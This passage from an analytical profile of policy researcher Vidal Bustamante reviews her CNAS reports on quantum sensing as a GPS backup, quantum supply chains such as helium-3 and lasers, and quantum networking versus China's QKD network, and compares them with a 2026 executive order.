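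Vidal Bustamante has said little in public about why she moved from psychology to this kind of work. In 2024 she wrote that her doctoral research had informed her understanding of emerging technologies and their policy implications. According to her National Academies fellowship entry, she was interested in how policy can build a country's capacity for innovation and hoped for a full-time policy career after her doctorate. The 2022 article seems to link the two fields, since it applies her knowledge of sensors to a legal question. That link would explain only part of the move, because the article is about protecting people from a technology, while the Belfer paper is about helping a country develop and manufacture it. She has not explained that change of subject.

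## Quantum technology policy at CNAS

In 2024, Vidal Bustamante and Calidas found that the US government was more willing to fund basic research than factories. She also discusses this gap between laboratory and market in her three CNAS reports on quantum technology, which cover sensors, supply chains and networks. In each, she tries to identify which parts of the field deserve the limited federal money available.

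### Sensors as a backup for GPS

The first report, CNAS's *Atomic Advantage* (2025), is about positioning, navigation and timing (PNT), the services that tell users where they are, how to get somewhere and the exact time. GPS provides most of these services. A receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals sent by several satellites carrying atomic clocks. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to give a false position (spoofing). Interference already disrupts commercial flights, sometimes thousands a day, and hostile states are building weapons to destroy the satellites. Phone networks, power grids and banks also rely on GPS for precise time, and Vidal Bustamante says a broad attack could cost more than $1 billion a day.

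CNAS released the report on August 27, 2025, although the report's web page is dated May 28. On its page for a panel discussion held that August day, *Advancing America's Quantum Leadership with Next-Generation Sensors* (CNAS, 2025), the center wrote that the event "marked the release". A CNAS newsletter, *Sharper* (2025), featured the report eight days later. The earlier date may be when the web page was created.

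Vidal Bustamante proposes that ships and aircraft carry their own measuring instruments as a backup, so that they need no outside signal. Quantum sensors suit this because atoms of the same kind are identical and respond to light and microwaves at fixed frequencies. A quartz clock, by contrast, depends on the thickness of its crystal and drifts as the crystal ages.

Small errors matter because they add up. A clock that runs fast by one part in a trillion gains 86 nanoseconds a day, and a radio signal travels 26 meters in 86 nanoseconds. Accelerometers and gyroscopes have a similar problem, since they estimate position by adding up every movement from a known starting point. Magnetometers and gravimeters avoid this buildup of errors by comparing the local magnetic or gravity field with a map.

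MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, had compared these devices with conventional ones in *Quantum vs. Classical Complementary PNT* (2023). It was more cautious about most of the quantum devices.

| Quantum sensor | Its use without GPS | MITRE's assessment in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic clock | Keeps exact time | Already standard in satellite navigation and telecommunications, though quartz is steadier over the first few seconds |
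| Accelerometer | Tracks changes in speed | Likely to stay accurate for longer than mechanical devices, but may perform little better overall at the same size and power |
| Gyroscope | Tracks turns | May never beat conventional gyroscopes in practice |
| Magnetometer | Finds position on a magnetic map | Has worked in trial flights, but needs good maps and does badly where the field varies little |
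| Gravimeter | Finds position on a gravity map | Early tests only, with the same map problems |

Vidal Bustamante writes that quantum sensors can "back up and even outperform" today's GPS-based services. That may be true for submarines, since GPS signals cannot reach them underwater. As a general claim, it goes further than MITRE's finding that no alternative matched GPS for worldwide coverage and accuracy. Some of MITRE's doubts about the hardware may be out of date, but a better magnetometer would not help much where the magnetic field hardly changes.

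She made a shorter version of the case in September 2025 in *A Strategic Bet to Advance America's Quantum Leadership* (Just Security), writing that quantum sensors, unlike alternatives based on radar, lidar and cameras, emit no signals and work in any weather. Cameras emit nothing either, although they need a clear view. More importantly, conventional accelerometers and gyroscopes share both advantages, and most aircraft and submarines already carry them. Quantum versions are therefore worth their cost only if they drift less. She acknowledges in her report that many prototypes are still too fragile and bulky for wide use.

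The Quantum Economic Development Consortium (QED-C), an industry group, makes a narrower case in *Quantum Sensing and National Security*. It considers precision timing the clearest near-term opportunity and wants buyers to judge a sensor by its effect on a mission rather than its sensitivity in the laboratory. This caution deserves some weight because the group has an interest in selling the technology. QED-C's position, like MITRE's comparison, suggests that clocks are the strongest part of Vidal Bustamante's argument.

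### Why the money goes to computing

About 80 percent of private investment in US quantum technology goes to computing and 9 percent to sensing, according to *Atomic Advantage*. The figures, from the data company Global Quantum Intelligence, cover only venture capital in start-ups. They leave out what large companies such as IBM and Google spend on their own quantum computers, so the real gap between computing and sensing is probably wider.

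Vidal Bustamante argues that computing dominates the headlines, while markets may undervalue reliable navigation and timing. GPS is also free, so most civilian users have little reason to buy a backup before they lose the signal. She concludes that the government has to create the early demand.

Federal research money is much more evenly divided between sensing and computing. Her March 2026 report with Burke lists $1.20 billion for sensing and $1.36 billion for computing from fiscal 2019 to 2024. She objected to newer defense bills. A House draft for fiscal 2025 moved $45 million from a sensing program to one for testing quantum computers, and in September 2025 she wrote that the next bills would cut funding for sensing and alternative navigation by roughly 40 percent.

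Her main recommendation was a Joint Quantum Office in the Pentagon to coordinate the armed services' research and purchasing. She also wanted the department's PNT Oversight Council, which had concentrated on modernizing GPS, to specify which vehicles and weapons should get alternatives and by when. Successful trials on military platforms would then lead to small production orders. For civilian users, she proposed pilot projects and financial incentives in sectors such as energy, banking and telecommunications. She urged Congress to renew the research programs of the 2018 National Quantum Initiative Act, which had expired in 2023.

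### Low demand and thin supply

Sensor makers also had trouble buying parts. Vidal Bustamante and Burke examine this problem across the field in *Quantum's Industrial Moment*, which is about enabling technologies: the lasers, cooling systems, materials and chip fabrication that companies use to build quantum devices. Those companies order too few parts to justify a production line. Without one, parts remain expensive, slow to arrive and often unreliable. That holds back the finished devices, which keeps orders for parts low.

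Their clearest example is Vixar, a Minnesota company that was once the only US commercial supplier of a tiny laser for compact quantum clocks and sensors. The world market was about 50,000 units a year. The lighting and sensor company ams OSRAM bought Vixar in 2018 and dropped the quantum line to focus on lasers for uses such as facial recognition in smartphones, a market of hundreds of millions. When a supplier leaves, its customers must redesign their products, buy abroad or make the part themselves. Several firms may then do the same work separately, leaving even less business for a future supplier.

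Helium-3 is a harder case because its supply does not readily grow with demand. This rare form of helium comes mostly from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in nuclear programs. Quantum computers built from superconducting circuits need it for dilution refrigerators, which cool them to thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. Each refrigerator takes 10 to 100 liters at $2,500 to $3,000 a liter, so the gas alone costs between $25,000 and $300,000. The Department of Energy's program supplies 8,000 to 10,000 liters a year, some of which goes to other users, such as makers of radiation detectors. A Canadian source adds an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 liters to world supply.

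The severity of the shortage depends on how many refrigerators a large quantum computer needs, and the report gives inconsistent figures. In one estimate, the best current refrigerators can each hold roughly 1,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. At that capacity, a million-qubit machine would need about 1,000 refrigerators. Even at 10 liters each, they would take 10,000 liters, a full year of the department's supply. But the report also estimates that a million-qubit machine would need only "dozens" of today's refrigerators.

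Vidal Bustamante and Burke propose recovering helium-3 from old neutron detectors. They estimate that this could meet projected US quantum demand for close to a decade, though the estimate is subject to the same uncertainty. They also recommend a reserve for quantum users and research into refrigerators that need less of the gas. Some types of quantum computer do not need helium-3. Those that use individual atoms as qubits work largely near room temperature, and those that use light can cool their detectors with ordinary helium.

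### Paying for parts and factories

The US government has mostly funded quantum research and complete machines. Of about $5.1 billion in federal quantum research spending between 2019 and 2024, less than 12 percent went to enabling technologies and manufacturing infrastructure. Vidal Bustamante and Burke took this figure from a budget category that also includes unrelated work, such as assessing cybersecurity risks, so the true direct share is lower. The category excludes money that reached suppliers through contracts with the makers of computers and sensors. Vidal Bustamante and Burke argue that this indirect funding has failed to build a supplier base. The Vixar case supports their argument, but the budget data alone are not enough to prove it.

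They propose several ways to spend the money:

- multiyear research programs for lasers and cooling systems, with suppliers and computer makers working as funded teams
- shared government laboratories where small companies can test parts without buying equipment that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars
- early government purchases, so that suppliers can expect orders
- quantum production lines inside existing commercial chip factories, partly funded through the CHIPS Act.

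They are wary of one condition the Trump administration was considering, a government stake in the companies it funds, because strong companies can raise money elsewhere and may refuse, which would leave the program with the weakest applicants. They would have the government use such stakes selectively, alongside loans and production incentives.

Vidal Bustamante and Burke also discuss trade policy. Many US quantum companies depend on European parts, often with no domestic alternative. Some components cost millions of dollars, so even a modest tariff can cost as much as an engineer's annual salary. Meanwhile, research exemptions let US universities and companies import Chinese components at little or no extra cost. Vidal Bustamante and Burke criticize the European Union for limiting public quantum funding to companies based there, whereas eight of the 18 companies in a major Pentagon quantum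 computing program are foreign. They suggest lowering US tariffs in return for access to European research and purchasing programs. Vidal Bustamante had already called for "calibrating tariffs and export controls" in her September 2025 article.

The report's emphasis on lasers and light-carrying chips follows from its technical analysis, since most types of quantum device use them. It also coincides with Burke's commercial interest in optical components, and the section on them includes a picture of his company's hardware. Independent estimates of what each shortage costs would make it easier to judge the report's order of priorities.

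Vidal Bustamante's view of quantum computing had also become more optimistic. In September 2025, when she was arguing for sensors, she wrote that its practical uses could be "a decade or more away". Six months later, she and Burke expected both sensors and computers to begin practical use within three to five years, citing rapid progress in hardware and algorithms. The two forecasts are compatible if first uses come long before large benefits. But the later one weakens the argument for favoring sensors on the grounds that quantum computers are far off.

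### Links inside a data center

In *The Entanglement Edge*, Vidal Bustamante and Peirce argue that the most urgent use of quantum networks is to build larger computers by joining processors in the same building. Every design limits how many qubits one processor can control reliably. Engineers could get around this limit by connecting several processors through entanglement, a correlation between particles with no equivalent in classical physics, so that they work as one machine.

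Each operation between two processors uses up an entangled connection, so the system must keep making new ones. Experts estimate that a reliable computer needs tens of thousands to millions of connections a second, each with a quality above 98 or 99 percent of the ideal. Processors that use trapped ions (electrically charged atoms) have come closest in experiments, reaching 97 percent, but fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and the connections can form several hundred times too slowly. Superconducting processors have been linked over about a meter, along a path that must stay close to absolute zero. Even the report's first priority is therefore still some way from working.

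Distance makes all of this harder. In good telecommunications fiber, roughly one photon in a hundred survives 100 kilometers and one in ten thousand survives 200. Ordinary networks boost a fading signal by copying it, but nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so long links need quantum repeaters, which would create entanglement over short segments and then join them. No one has yet demonstrated a complete repeater system.

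The benefits of long-distance links are also smaller. A company can add computing power more efficiently by putting more processors in one building than by connecting distant ones. Linking sensors through entanglement reduces only the noise from quantum randomness, but vibration, temperature and weather usually cause more trouble. Vidal Bustamante and Peirce therefore want to continue long-distance research on a modest scale and compare the results with conventional alternatives. They would spend more on links between processors, and they consider a new Pentagon program that connects different types of qubit too small at up to $2 million per participant over two years.

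Their ranking relies partly on what quantum computing companies told them or published in their plans. These companies benefit from public money for such links, but the physics of signal loss independently supports the same order.

### China's 10,000 kilometers of fiber

China has built the world's largest network for quantum key distribution (QKD), with more than 10,000 kilometers of fiber across 80 cities. In QKD, the sender encodes a secret key in photons. An eavesdropper who measures the photons disturbs them, and the resulting errors reveal the intrusion. The sender and receiver then use the key to encrypt their messages in the conventional way.

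Ten months before the CNAS report, Kennedy and Dunn (2025) warned in *Leading at Light Speed* that the United States must not fall behind in quantum communications, arguing that authoritarian rivals were already using quantum tools. Vidal Bustamante and Peirce accept that China leads in quantum communications networks but doubt how much the lead is worth.

Quantum key distribution (QKD) offers less protection than people often assume. Photons are lost along the fiber, so China's 2,000-kilometer line between Beijing and Shanghai needs 32 relay stations, each of which has to be trusted with the key. QKD also does not verify who is at the other end. The US National Security Agency and several allied agencies prefer post-quantum cryptography, new mathematical methods that run on existing networks and should resist quantum computers. In November 2025, an influential Chinese government advisory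 body concluded that these methods were enough for most users.

Second, the network lacks the equipment for linking quantum computers. QKD can tolerate heavy losses because a lost photon only slows key production. Linking computers requires both ends of a connection to succeed together. It also requires entanglement sources and often quantum memories, which basic QKD does not use.

One of their supporting arguments is too strong. They write that a break in post-quantum cryptography would also undermine QKD, because QKD needs conventional methods to check identities. But the two sides can check identities with a secret they shared in advance, which would still work after such a break. Distributing those secrets across a large network is inconvenient, so this option mainly suits a few high-value links, which is roughly where the authors accept that QKD could be useful.

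The report acknowledges that China's fiber, satellite ground stations and experienced teams could help with later networks. In February 2026, Chinese researchers demonstrated an advanced, entanglement-based form of QKD over 100 kilometers of fiber, and its authors knew of no comparable US result. The report concludes that China has a head start in experience, and that the United States should watch China closely without copying its network. It also urges Washington to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography and keep its allies on compatible standards.

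### Government action since the reports

On June 22, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that matches several of Vidal Bustamante's recommendations. The White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026) gave the Pentagon 60 days to choose at least three quantum sensor projects, with the aim of fielding the sensors by September 30, 2028. In September 2025, she had written that targeted federal programs could speed up deployment within three years, or by about the same date. She had also asked for a national sensing strategy with explicit timelines, and the order requires the Commerce and Energy departments, the National Science Foundation and NASA to draw up plans for sensing and networking, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

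GovCIO Media's *White House Bets Government Demand Can Accelerate Quantum Industry* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to build the industry through government demand, the same logic as in her March report. Breaking Defense's *Executive order jumpstarts Pentagon's quantum sensor projects* (2026) reports that a second order the same day dealt with the threat from quantum codebreaking.

The match is less clear for computing. The administration wants the Energy Department to build a quantum supercomputer with the Pentagon's help. Vidal Bustamante and Burke had recommended that the government buy quantum computers for scientific research, but also warned that money for complete machines does not reliably reach the makers of parts. The project's contracts will determine whether it helps those suppliers.

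None of this shows that her reports influenced the orders. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had announced field tests of quantum sensors in March 2025, before *Atomic Advantage* came out, and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had named supply chains as a quantum priority that year. An executive order cannot provide new money, so the sensor projects still depend on Congress. She had criticized its defense bills for cutting this kind of work.
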